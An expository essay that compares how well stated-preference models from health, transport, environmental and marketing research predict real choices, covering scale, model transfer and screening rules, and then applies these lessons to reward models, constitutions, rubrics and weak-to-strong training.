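*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of this kind, including the Dutch one. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 89% of the people who later accepted a vaccine, test or treatment, and 52% of those who declined. An earlier review, *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018), found 88% and 34%. Much of the apparent improvement comes from three studies by one research team, without which the 2025 figures fall to 85% and 39%.

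Both reviews leave open whether the models beat a simple guess. The counts that Zhang and colleagues publish make it possible to compare each model with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. These are five of their twelve datasets:

| Choice | Accepted | Model correct | Simple rule correct | Decliners identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination, 2019 study | 63% | 94% | 63% | 94% |
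| Bowel cancer screening, 2019 study | 92% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Bowel cancer screening, 2022 study | 92% | 90% | 92% | 6% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination | 84% | 80% | 84% | 15% |
| Heart screening at a pharmacy | 29% | 43% | 71% | 22% |

The model beat the simple rule in six of the twelve and lost to it in the other six. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the rule uses the actual uptake, which nobody knows in advance for a new treatment. An experiment that loses to the rule could still give a useful forecast of total demand. The pharmacy experiment lost and also forecast demand poorly, predicting that 82% of people would accept screening when 29% did.

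The flu result, from De Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues' *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019), is the most impressive transfer in the table. The study used six versions of a choice experiment. De Bekker-Grob said, in ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), that such experiments can predict choices if the model allows people to differ in both their preferences and their consistency. That may be necessary, but it isn't enough, because the 2022 screening study used a similar type of model and shared an author with the flu study, yet identified only 3 of the 48 people who declined. Flu vaccination is also offered every year, so many respondents may have been reporting a habit.

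### The scale parameter

Consistency enters the logit model through the scale parameter, written μ:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma\big(\mu\,(u_i - u_j)\big)$$

A higher scale means less noise in people's choices. When one option scores 1 point higher than the other, people choose it 73% of the time at a scale of 1 and 60% at a scale of 0.4. People can therefore have the same preferences in two contexts and still produce quite different choice shares.

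In data from a single context, only the product of the scale and the weights is identifiable. Software normally sets the scale to 1, so any noise shrinks the weights instead. That makes it misleading to compare weights from two contexts directly. Suppose the company surveys its employees about holidays and later collects real holiday bookings:

| | Survey | Bookings: same preferences, more noise | Bookings: changed preferences |
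|---|---|---|---|
| Price, per 100 euros | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Time, per hour | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Each connection | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Value of an hour saved | 50 euros | 50 euros | 20 euros |

In the middle column, every weight is 0.4 times its survey value. The survey model would still rank all flights correctly, but it would overestimate how many people choose the best one. In the last column, the weight of time relative to money has changed, so the survey model would rank some flights in the wrong order.

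Haghani and colleagues say that choices in surveys are usually less noisy than choices in real life, and that the four fields come closest to agreement on differences in scale. Some early environmental studies and a study of doctors prescribing medication for alcoholism found that stated and revealed choices led to similar conclusions once the researchers allowed for scale.

However, scale can't explain every overconfident forecast. Zhang and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment that predicted 54% of cataract patients and 59% of breast cancer patients would choose the hospital with the best care, but only 34% and 22% did. Extra noise would flatten the shares in this way, but many of the breast cancer patients went to a nearby hospital, which suggests that distance mattered more to them than the survey implied.

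### Separating changed weights from changed scale

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test in 1993 that distinguishes the two explanations. It compares log-likelihoods, which measure how probable a model makes the recorded choices (closer to zero is better). The steps are as follows, with invented numbers for the company's survey and bookings:

1. Fit a separate model to each dataset. The log-likelihoods are −540 for the survey and −610 for the bookings, or −1,150 together.
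2. Fit one set of weights to both datasets, with a single extra number that multiplies every score in the bookings. The log-likelihood is −1,151. Twice the loss is 2. The joint model has four free numbers instead of six, and if the weights really are the same up to scale, twice the loss will exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with shared weights.
3. Fit the joint model again with the multiplier fixed at 1. The log-likelihood falls to −1,160. Twice the further loss is 18, far above the threshold of 3.84 for one number, so the bookings have a different scale.

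If the loss in step 2 is too large, the test stops there. The two datasets have no common set of weights, so a difference in scale no longer has a clear meaning. Plotting one set of weights against the other helps to show why. If only the scale differs, the points lie near a straight line through the origin, and a weight that has changed lies away from it.

With a small sample, the test may miss a real change in the weights, while a very large sample will reveal changes too small to matter. Passing the test also gives no evidence about attributes that neither dataset includes. The scale can fall when a modeller pools people with opposite preferences, because those preferences partly cancel. A developer who mistakes this for random error might collect more answers from the same people, when the model needs information about who is choosing.

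### Moving a model to another city

Travel surveys are expensive, so transport planners have a strong reason to reuse models. In 1976 Terry Atherton and Moshe Ben-Akiva took a model of how commuters in Washington, D.C., chose between driving alone, sharing a car and using public transport, and applied it to New Bedford, Massachusetts, and to Los Angeles. They found the weights similar enough across the cities for the model to be useful, and compared ways of updating it with a small local sample.

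The cheapest update keeps the weights and re-estimates only the constants. Suppose a transferred model predicts that 30% of commuters will take the bus, and a local survey finds 20%. If all commuters face the same options, the bus constant has to change by

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx -0.54$$

A sample of 400 people is enough to estimate a 20% share to within about four percentage points, but estimating every weight in the model well usually takes far more people. The constant accounts for whatever the features leave out, such as how safe or clean the local buses are. But because the constant is set to make the corrected model match the current bus share, that match is no evidence that the model will predict what happens when fares rise.

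Atherton and Ben-Akiva had the most success with a Bayesian update, which averages the old and new weights according to their precision. If the old weight on travel time is −0.50 with a standard error of 0.05, and a small local sample gives −0.20 with a standard error of 0.15, the combined weight is −0.47. This works well if the true weights are the same in both cities. If they differ, the large old sample pulls the combined weight away from the correct local value. Ben-Akiva and Denis Bolduc proposed a method in 1987 that allows for a real difference between the two cities.

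Frank Koppelman and Chester Wilmot introduced a helpful yardstick in 1982. Their transfer index compares the transferred model with two others on the new city's data. One is a model fitted locally, and the other knows only the overall share of each option:

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{LL_{\text{transferred}} - LL_{\text{shares}}}{LL_{\text{local}} - LL_{\text{shares}}}$$

Here LL is the log-likelihood. If the three log-likelihoods are −620 for the transferred model, −600 for the local one and −700 for the shares, the index is 0.8, so the transferred model gives 80% of the improvement that local data would. A negative index means the planner would do better to use the shares than the transferred model. Koppelman and Wilmot moved models between parts of the Washington area. Statistical tests often rejected the hypothesis that the weights were identical, but the transferred models still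 gave useful predictions. Koppelman, Wilmot and Geok-Koon Kuah later found that re-estimating the constants improved transferred models considerably, and that re-estimating the scale could improve them further.

The best-known successful forecast applied a model to a new travel option within the same region. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, Daniel McFadden and colleagues fitted a logit model to commuters' existing choices and described the railway by the same features, such as time and cost. They forecast that 6.3% of commuters would use it, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual figure was 6.2%. McFadden later acknowledged that the close match was partly luck.

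### Moving values to another site

When environmental economists can't afford a new survey to value a cleaner lake, they may borrow an estimate from a study of another lake. This practice is called benefit transfer. Researchers test it at sites that have their own survey, and measure the error as the difference between the borrowed and local values, divided by the local value. If the borrowed value is 40 euros per household and the local value is 28, the error is 43%.

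In 2013 Sapna Kaul, Kevin Boyle and colleagues analysed 1,071 errors, drawn from 31 studies, that arose when a value estimated in one place was applied to another. The median error was 39%, but the largest was about 7,500%. An economist who transfers a value this way will therefore often get a usable estimate and occasionally an absurd one, and can't tell which without local data.

Transferring a function, which adjusts the value for features such as income and water quality, tended to produce smaller errors than transferring a single value. Randall Rosenberger's 2015 compilation gives median errors of 36% for functions and 45% for single values. The mean errors were 65% and 140%, so functions seem to help mainly by avoiding the largest errors. Combining several source studies also reduced errors, as did choosing a similar site when transferring a single value.

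Transfer errors measure disagreement between two estimates, and the local estimate often comes from a survey too. If people at two lakes say they would pay twice what they actually would, the transfer error between the lakes could still be zero.

### What tests of reward models seldom check

An annotator who picks the better of two chatbot responses is usually stating a preference without acting on it, because they don't have to rely on the advice or run the code. Health economists address this gap in *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health* (Ride, Goranitis and colleagues), whose first item is to describe the real-world choice and decision maker that the experiment represents. A developer who did the same for a reward model would have to say whose choice it predicts, and could then check whether people acted on the responses they had preferred.

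Behaviour isn't always the right target, though. An economist forecasting vaccine demand needs to know what parents will do, but a person who asks an assistant for help saving money may want it to follow their stated plan rather than their spending. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers AI agents that act on a user's attitude to risk, and leaves open whether they should follow what the user says, what the user does, or something in between.

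Tests of reward models on new datasets usually report the share of comparisons the model orders correctly. This share can fall because the new annotators have different preferences or because their choices are noisier. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly, and the two responses in each pair differ by 1 point. Its accuracy will be 73% if the new annotators have a scale of 1, and 60% if they have a scale of 0.4. The 13-point drop comes entirely from noise. A neural network has too many weights for Swait and Louviere's comparison, but a developer can fit a single multiplier to its scores on the new data. If a reward model trained on plenty of the new data predicts no better than the rescaled one, noise is a more likely explanation for the drop than changed preferences.

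Differences in scale can also do harm during training. If annotators agree more about code than about poetry, a model fitted to both will tend to learn larger score gaps for code, even if people care just as much about good poems. Training that maximises the score will then prioritise improving code over improving poetry.

Koppelman and Wilmot's index compares a transferred model with a locally fitted one, so it would show whether a low score on a new dataset leaves any room for improvement. The transport planners' simplest repair, adjusting a constant, would help only if the constant applied to one type of response, such as refusals, because a constant added to every response cancels out of every comparison. If a reward model ranks ordinary answers well in a new setting but favours refusals too often, a few hundred local comparisons between answers and refusals might be enough to correct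 it.

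## Rules and scores tested on the same choices

Shoppers facing dozens of products usually cut the list to a few they take seriously, known as the consideration set, and then choose among those. Choice experiments usually assume instead that people weigh every option. Dzyabura (2012), in *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies*, reports that a typical US car buyer considers fewer than 10 of more than 350 models. This first cut often looks more like a set of rules than a score, which makes it a good place to compare the two, and marketing researchers have fitted both to the same people's choices.

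### Screening rules

Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2010), in *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, asked students in Hong Kong to write an e-mail telling a friend how to pick a mobile phone for them. One student wanted only a silver or black phone, made by Sony Ericsson or Nokia, with a camera of at least 2 megapixels. This is a conjunctive rule, under which a phone has to meet every requirement.

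A lexicographic rule sorts the phones by the most important feature and uses the next feature only to break ties. Someone might put the phones with the best cameras first and, among those, prefer a Nokia. A disjunction of conjunctions lists alternative sets of requirements, and a phone passes if it meets every requirement in at least one set. A buyer might accept a Nokia with a good camera, or any phone that costs less than HK$1,200.

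If the data only record which phones someone would consider, a lexicographic rule with a cut-off looks the same as a conjunctive one. The difference appears when the available phones change. If no phone in a shop meets the requirements, the conjunctive buyer leaves with nothing, while the lexicographic buyer still takes the phone with the best camera.

Scores can also imitate rules. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 on three features, a phone that has only the first feature beats a phone that has the other two, so the score behaves lexicographically. With three equal weights and a threshold equal to their sum, it behaves like a conjunctive rule. But a simple additive score can't reproduce every disjunction of conjunctions. Suppose a buyer accepts a small phone with a basic camera (as a spare) or a large phone with a good camera (for daily use), and nothing else. The total score of the two accepted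 phones is

$$(\text{small} + \text{basic}) + (\text{large} + \text{good}) = (\text{small} + \text{good}) + (\text{large} + \text{basic})$$

which is also the total score of the two rejected phones. Both accepted phones can't be above the threshold while both rejected phones are below it. The modeller would have to add a term for the combination of size and camera.

An additive score can reproduce many rules, so even if it predicts choices well, people may not be trading features off against each other. Researchers therefore also fit a restricted score, in which no feature can count more than a few times as much as another. If the restricted score predicts worse than the unrestricted one, some features probably override the rest.

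### Predicting which GPS devices people consider

Dzyabura, John Hauser and three other researchers studied which handheld GPS devices people would consider buying. They analysed answers from 580 German consumers, each randomly assigned to one of five versions of the task. In the main version, each person saw 32 devices with different combinations of sixteen features, such as brand, battery life and screen colour, and marked the ones they would consider. After brain-teasers to clear their memory, they did the same for 32 new devices. The researchers fitted each model to the first set of answers and used it to predict the second.

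Sixteen features with two levels each allow 34,112 patterns of up to four requirements, and each person gave only 32 yes-or-no answers. Many patterns will fit those answers by accident. One of the team's algorithms guards against this by minimising, for each person,

$$\text{wrong acceptances} + \text{wrong rejections} + \gamma \times \text{number of patterns}$$

A second pattern is worth adding only if it removes more than γ errors. The algorithm breaks ties in favour of patterns that also fit other people.

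People considered about seven of the 32 new devices, so a model that rejects every device is right 77.5% of the time. The team therefore added an information measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It gives 0% to a model that rejects everything or guesses at random while getting the number of devices about right, and 100% to perfect predictions.

| Model | Correct predictions | Information measure |
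|---|---|---|
| Disjunctions of conjunctions, logical analysis | 82.2% | 34.6% |
| Disjunctions of conjunctions, penalised search | 81.9% | 32.0% |
| Additive score, machine learning | 80.6% | 23.0% |
| Additive score, Bayesian | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| Conjunctive rule, Bayesian | 77.7% | 6.2% |
| Conjunctive rule, machine learning | 52.6% | 13.3% |
| Reject every device | 77.5% | 0% |

The best rules beat the best additive score by 1.6 percentage points, or about half a device in 32. Their lead on the information measure is larger, partly because the additive score underestimated how many devices people would consider. That error is in the threshold and might be easy to fix by re-estimating it, as transport planners re-estimate a model's constants when they move it to another city.

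The fitting method also matters a great deal. Switching from the Bayesian method to machine learning raised the additive score's information measure by 8 points but reduced the conjunctive rule's correct predictions by a third. Allowing rules to contain "or" can't explain much of their success, because the penalised search chose a single pattern for 93% of people, and a conjunctive rule can express any single pattern. Keeping the rules short seems to have mattered more. Without the penalties, the search's correct predictions fell from 81.9% to 75.7%, below the additive score and below rejecting everything. However, the search still reached 29.6% on the information measure, higher than the additive score.

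Two models with similar accuracy can make different predictions about a product that doesn't exist yet. In a simulation that changed a device's brand to Garmin and raised its price by $50, the rules predicted that more people would consider it, and the additive score predicted fewer. Under the rules, only 12% of people screened on brand, but most of those wanted a Garmin, whereas under the additive score 54% leaned slightly towards the rival brand, Magellan. When the simulation instead added an extra-bright display for the same $50, the additive score predicted an 11% gain and the rules 2%, because many people who insisted on a bright display also ruled out the higher price. The validation task could not show which simulated forecast was right.

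The other versions of the task changed how people gave their answers. People who picked out the devices they would consider chose 4.3 on average. Those who marked every device as considered or not kept 7.8, and those who picked out the devices they would reject kept 10.6. The groups that kept more devices also used more complicated rules. Nobody in the first group needed a second pattern, but 7.1% of the second group and 9.8% of the third did.

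Disjunctions of conjunctions scored highest on the information measure in every version, and also did well with text-only descriptions and with American business students. But each person saw only one version, so the researchers always predicted answers using a model fitted to that same version. Rules learned from people picking devices to keep would probably have been much too strict for people picking devices to reject.

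### Phones and cars

Ding and colleagues compared models that learn from choices with rules that people state. In their phone study, 143 students marked which of 32 phones they would consider, and also wrote instructions for a buyer in a form with separate boxes. They then judged 32 new phones, wrote an e-mail to a friend, and judged another 32 phones three weeks later. Each student had a 1-in-30 chance of winning a phone, which the researchers would pick using one of these answers.

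The car study was a harder test of the models because the cars varied on eleven features, including brand, which had 20 options. In the study, 204 students at a US university judged 30 cars each. They also wrote an e-mail and completed Casemap, an established questionnaire that asks which features are unacceptable and how important the others are. The researchers bought insurance to offer one student a chance at $40,000 towards a car. About a week later, the students judged 30 more cars.

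The table shows each model's score on the information measure. Ding and colleagues calculated the measure slightly differently from the GPS team, so the percentages can be compared only within each study.

| Model | Phones, same session | Phones, three weeks later | Cars, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mailed instructions | 27.6% | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| Structured form or Casemap | 19.5% | 19.7% | 7.8% |
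| Additive score | 25.3% | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| Restricted additive score | 19.3% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Lexicographic rules | 24.5% | 23.0% | Too slow to compute |
| Disjunctions of conjunctions | 23.2% | 22.4% | Too slow to compute |

For phones, the e-mails, the free additive score and both kinds of learned rule were statistically tied. The restricted score was significantly worse, which suggests that some features overrode others. The free additive score did well because it can reproduce that pattern. Ding and colleagues note that, in earlier research, rules did slightly better for unfamiliar products but not for familiar ones. That fits the GPS result, since the devices were fairly new to buyers at the time, whereas Hong Kong students knew phones well.

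For cars, the e-mails scored about twice as high as the additive score. But the two also drew on different information. The e-mails contained what people said about themselves, while the score had to be inferred from 30 yes-or-no answers, which are very few for estimating separate weights on 20 brands and ten other features. The comparison also included no learned rules, so the result is better evidence for asking people than for using rules. The second essay in Dzyabura's thesis partly fills this gap with a survey of 872 people for an American carmaker. A faster algorithm chose each question based on the earlier answers, and the learned rules predicted later answers better than a compensatory model, in which strong features make up for weak ones.

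Seventy-eight per cent of the phone e-mails mixed eliminations with preferences. One student, for example, ruled out pink but only preferred a slide phone. Only one student's e-mail consisted entirely of eliminations. When Ding and colleagues used the eliminations alone, the score on the information measure dropped from about 27% to 14.9%. They also needed to know how many phones each student would consider, which they took from the student's earlier choices.

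Practice helped people state their rules. In the car study, the e-mails scored 16.1% when students had done another task first and 8.4% when the e-mail came first. Without practice, the e-mails' lead over the other methods was not statistically significant. The phone e-mails always came after 64 phones, so they had this advantage too. Students may have needed practice to notice rules they already had, or they may have worked out the rules during the survey, in which case there is less reason to expect them to use the same rules in a shop.

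The format of the question also mattered. Casemap missed more of the cars that students went on to consider than the other methods did, and Ding and colleagues suspect that structured questions lead people to overstate what they would refuse. People have long told researchers that a feature is unacceptable and then chosen products that have it. A developer who asks people for their "dealbreakers" may therefore collect more rules than they actually follow.

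Rules predict preferences less well once the unsuitable options have been removed. Ding and colleagues also asked students to rank the phones they would consider. Three weeks later, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.40 for the additive score, 0.38 for the e-mails and 0.27 for the learned lexicographic rules. An additive score may therefore suit the final choice even for someone who uses rules to screen options.

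The three-week delay is a mild change of context. The students, interface, features, prize and number of phones stayed the same, and the new phones came from the same experimental design. Apart from the time and the particular phones, only the place changed. The students did the first session in a campus computer laboratory and could do the second on any computer with an internet connection. Every model lost about two points or less, so no representation withstood the delay noticeably better than another. The comparison is closer to a measure of held-out accuracy after a delay than to a test of transfer. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real shops may take more or less effort to browse, which would change how many phones people consider, and they leave open whether the rules can predict sales of a new product.

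### When the menu gets longer

Changing the number of options may affect rules and scores more than letting a few weeks pass. Comparing 32 phones on seven features means considering 224 pieces of information, whereas checking the brand first can quickly rule out most of the phones. Hauser (2014), in *Consideration-set heuristics*, argues that screening by simple rules is rational when there are many products or features to examine. A buyer who ignores all cheap phones will occasionally miss an excellent one, but finding it might take more time than it is worth.

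In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people have several strategies and switch between them according to the effort and accuracy a task requires. Studies of consumers fit this pattern. Ding and colleagues report that rules describe about half to two-thirds of people better than compensatory models do, and that the share is higher when people have more products to evaluate. Dzyabura describes interviews with 38 buyers about 100 real cars, in which 76% of the buyers used rules that allow no trade-offs and most took less than five seconds per car.

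Suppose a buyer slightly prefers Nokia to Motorola but cares more about the camera. Offered a Motorola with a good camera and a Nokia with a poor one, the buyer compares them and takes the Motorola. In a shop with 100 phones, the same buyer has the same tastes but switches strategy and looks only at the Nokias. A score fitted to choices between pairs would rank the good Motorola highly in the shop, although the buyer never looks at it. A "Nokia only" rule fitted to choices in the shop would wrongly predict that the buyer takes the Nokia from the pair.

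The company's travel assistant could run into this problem if it learned from employees choosing among five proposed flights and then had to predict what they would pick from 200 holiday packages. Adding more five-flight choices would not help. The assistant would need some data on choices from long lists, or a model that screens options when the list is long and weighs their features when it is short.

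This is a prediction from what is known about strategies. The GPS and phone studies did not test it, because they always showed people 32 products at a time. The GPS team refit three models using only the 17 most popular devices, and the rules still did best on the information measure. But people had judged those 17 while looking through all 32, so they had no reason to change their strategy.

### Principles in ordinary language

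For chatbots, nobody has a list of features like brand and camera resolution, so rules have to be in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the other direction, from judgements to principles. They look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

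1. A language model reads each pair of responses, sees which one the annotator preferred, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups suggestions with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one suggestion from each group, picked at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and answers that it favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant.
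5. The program discards principles that are wrong more often than right, or relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

A principle that gets 28 pairs right and 12 wrong has a net score of 16. A language model is given the finished constitution in its instructions and uses it to judge new pairs.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs, each judged by four people. They extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. The original choices left little room for improvement because the language models already agreed with most of them. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the worse response counted as preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for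 testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance on the reversed choices, even with the same constitutions that GPT-4o had written. Anthropic's Claude models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but were somewhat less accurate than GPT-4o. Newer models may follow unusual principles more reliably. Still, the experiment shows that the effect of a written rule depends on who or what interprets it, unlike the effect of a formal rule in a CP-net.

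Findeis and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on the same small datasets. It adapted only partly to the new preferences and did worse than the constitution. They think a reward model with far more data might outperform the constitution. Rules seem to need fewer comparisons here, probably in large part because the language model can interpret a word like "polite" before it is given any comparisons.

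None of this shows that the principles work in a new context, because the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. Changing the reader is a different kind of transfer. Findeis and colleagues also point out that several constitutions can fit the same choices, just as several pairs of weights fitted the work bookings. The 10% cut-off could also drop a principle about medical emergencies because few of the source conversations involve them, even though a health service would need that principle every day.

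### Rubrics, their authors and the models that apply them

Since then, researchers have built reward models that grade responses against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model often writes a new rubric for each prompt. The usual alternative, a scalar reward model, produces a single score without giving reasons. *Open Rubric System* (2026) cites evidence that scalar models can fail on unfamiliar data and presents editable rubrics as a complement to them. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) notes that scalar models score highest on two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, but that superficial features of a response can skew their scores.

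Differences in accuracy between rubric and scalar models are hard to attribute to the rubrics themselves, because the models tend to differ in other ways too. In *CDRRM* (2026), the rubric model learns from justifications and preference labels generated by a teacher model with 235 billion parameters. The scalar models it is compared with are existing models from other teams, with at most 70 billion parameters where their names give a size. If the rubric model did better on a new dataset, information it learned from the teacher could be the reason.

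The quality of a rubric also depends on its author. In *C2* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned from both helpful and misleading rubrics and averaged 78.5% on preference benchmarks. That matched a judge of the same size that used rubrics from a model four times larger. So a better rubric author and better training in using rubrics can substitute for each other, and a comparison between rubric-based judges and scalar models could favor either one if it controls for neither factor.

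A rubric can also raise accuracy without being a faithful account of what makes a response good. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, argue that criteria written after seeing the candidate responses are tied to those responses. Their system writes criteria from the task alone, and on average it predicted preferences better than rubric models that compare responses in pairs. But when they trained the rubric writer further with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose while the rubrics became less faithful. They also found that a more accurate reward model did not necessarily train a better language model. Developers therefore can't assume that a plausible rubric with high accuracy will hold in a new context.

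A fair test would train a rubric model and a scalar model from the same base model on the same comparisons, then test both on a dataset with different prompts and annotators. It would also change the rubrics' author and the judge one at a time. Results so far suggest that these changes could matter more than the choice between rules and scores. For the phones, learned rules and the additive score differed by no more than about two points on the information measure. For the GPS devices, changing only the fitting method changed the additive score's result by eight points. On the reversed AlpacaEval choices, giving the same constitutions to a weaker model cut agreement from 66% to about 50%.

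The distinction between rules and scores is also becoming less sharp. *Support Vector Rubrics* learns a weight for each criterion from people's comparisons and adds up the weighted results, so its score is built from rules. Such a model can have the weaknesses of both, wrong weights and missing criteria.

People can read and change written criteria, which is a practical advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. If a constitution extracted from work bookings contained "prefer the direct flight, whatever it costs", someone at the travel company could see the problem and delete the principle before anyone booked a family holiday. With a scalar model, the company would need holiday bookings to discover the same mistake. But the principle might just as easily be "prefer the direct flight", and to see the problem, a reviewer would have to remember that the employer had paid for every trip.

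## How much accuracy reward models lose on new preference data

A scalar reward model contains no written principles for a reviewer to check, so researchers test it on preference comparisons from other datasets. They train it on one dataset, then compare its accuracy on held-out examples from that dataset with its accuracy on the others, called transfer accuracy. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

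In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to train a language model. The language model also wrote summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the human-written reference summaries, without any training on news.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model on English posts and summaries machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. The model's accuracy fell from 72.3% in English to 70.3% when only the posts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were, and 64.4% when both were. A good translation shouldn't change which summary people prefer, so this is close to pure covariate shift, although translation errors may have made some summaries worse. The average gap between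 the model's confidence and its accuracy also grew from about 15 percentage points to 20 when the summaries were translated.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested reward models on real datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Models that scored 71–83% on held-out comparisons from their own dataset averaged 62–69% on the others. Accuracy varied widely between datasets. For example, a small model trained on Anthropic's chat comparisons scored 70% on its own dataset, 69% on another chat dataset and 55% on summaries.

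The same study tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities can serve as an implicit reward model. The implicit model was about as accurate as a separate reward model on held-out data, but averaged 3 points lower on new data.

Studies since then have confirmed that accuracy usually falls, but they also show that the size of the fall is easy to misread.

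### Six datasets compared

Le and colleagues used three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The helpfulness datasets differ in many ways at once. People made binary choices for Anthropic Helpful and gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's assessments. The preferred response averages 56 tokens (word fragments) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3.

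The tables show the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B reward models trained on each dataset's original labels. Each row is a training dataset and each column a test dataset.

| Helpfulness | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

| Harmlessness | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
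|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The HelpSteer3 model's accuracy drops from 79.3% on its own dataset to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores 72.6% there. About 6.7 points of the 18.3-point loss therefore reflect harder comparisons, and training on Anthropic Helpful data could recover the other 11.6 or so. Koppelman and Wilmot's transfer index for travel models makes the same kind of correction, dividing a transferred model's improvement over a baseline by a locally trained model's improvement. With guessing as the baseline, the HelpSteer3 model achieves about half the improvement of the model trained on Anthropic Helpful.

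The RAIL model loses 21 points of accuracy on Anthropic Harmless but comes within 2.3 points of the model trained on that dataset, so the transfer mostly worked. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both models trained on other datasets beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

Across all pairs of datasets, including results for a second model family, Qwen3, reward models trained on one dataset and tested on another scored 8.4 points lower for helpfulness and 2.0 points lower for harmlessness than models trained on the test dataset's own preference data. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts, responses, annotators and labelling rules all changed together, so these experiments can't show why accuracy fell.

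### Labels from a weaker model

Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Developers may need this if AI systems produce work that people can't judge reliably. The small model (the teacher) learned from the original labels on half of a dataset, then labelled the other half to train the larger model (the student). The teachers had 1 billion parameters (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen3), and the students had 8 billion.

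The researchers measured how much the student improved on the teacher. If A(S, T) is accuracy on dataset T after training on dataset S, then

$$\text{source gain} = A_{\text{student}}(S,S) - A_{\text{teacher}}(S,S)$$

$$\text{target gain} = A_{\text{student}}(S,T) - A_{\text{teacher}}(S,T)$$

A third measure, the net transfer score, equals the target gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the source. The next table gives the accuracies of models trained on HelpSteer3 (HS) and tested on HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful (AH) and UltraFeedback (UF).

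| | Llama: HS | Llama: AH | Llama: UF | Qwen: HS | Qwen: AH | Qwen: UF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% | 75.7% | 59.4% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% | 72.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| SEAM student | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% | 64.2% | 67.6% | 73.2% |
| Anchored student | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% | 76.1% | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% | 79.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |

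The ordinary Llama student is more accurate than its teacher on HelpSteer3, but barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful.

In SEAM, the large model writes reasons based on principles and the small one chooses the label. Its students did worst on HelpSteer3 and best on Anthropic Helpful, so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have rejected the method that transferred best. The Llama student's net transfer score is −5.7, because its 15.7-point loss on HelpSteer3 outweighs its 9.9-point gain on Anthropic Helpful. That penalty makes sense for a model that has to work in both contexts, but accuracy in the new context is the better measure for a developer who only needs the model there. SEAM is not a general solution. On the harmlessness datasets, a Qwen student trained on RAIL scored below its teacher on RAIL and almost 11 points below it on Anthropic Harmless.

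The anchored student is Le and colleagues' own proposal. A neural network turns a text into internal representations, which are long lists of numbers, and computes the score from those. The researchers suspected that training on one dataset pushes the representations towards features that are useful only there. They therefore added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained network:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the labels} + \lambda \times \text{mean of } (h - h_{\text{pretrained}})^2$$

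Here h is the last layer's representation of the response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method added about 14% to training time in one representative run.

On average over all 24 transfers, ordinary students scored 6.4 points below a large model trained on the target dataset's original labels, anchored students scored 5.5 points below, and large models trained on the source dataset's original labels scored 5.2 points below. Anchoring therefore removed most of the loss caused by the teacher's mistakes but almost none of the loss caused by changing datasets.

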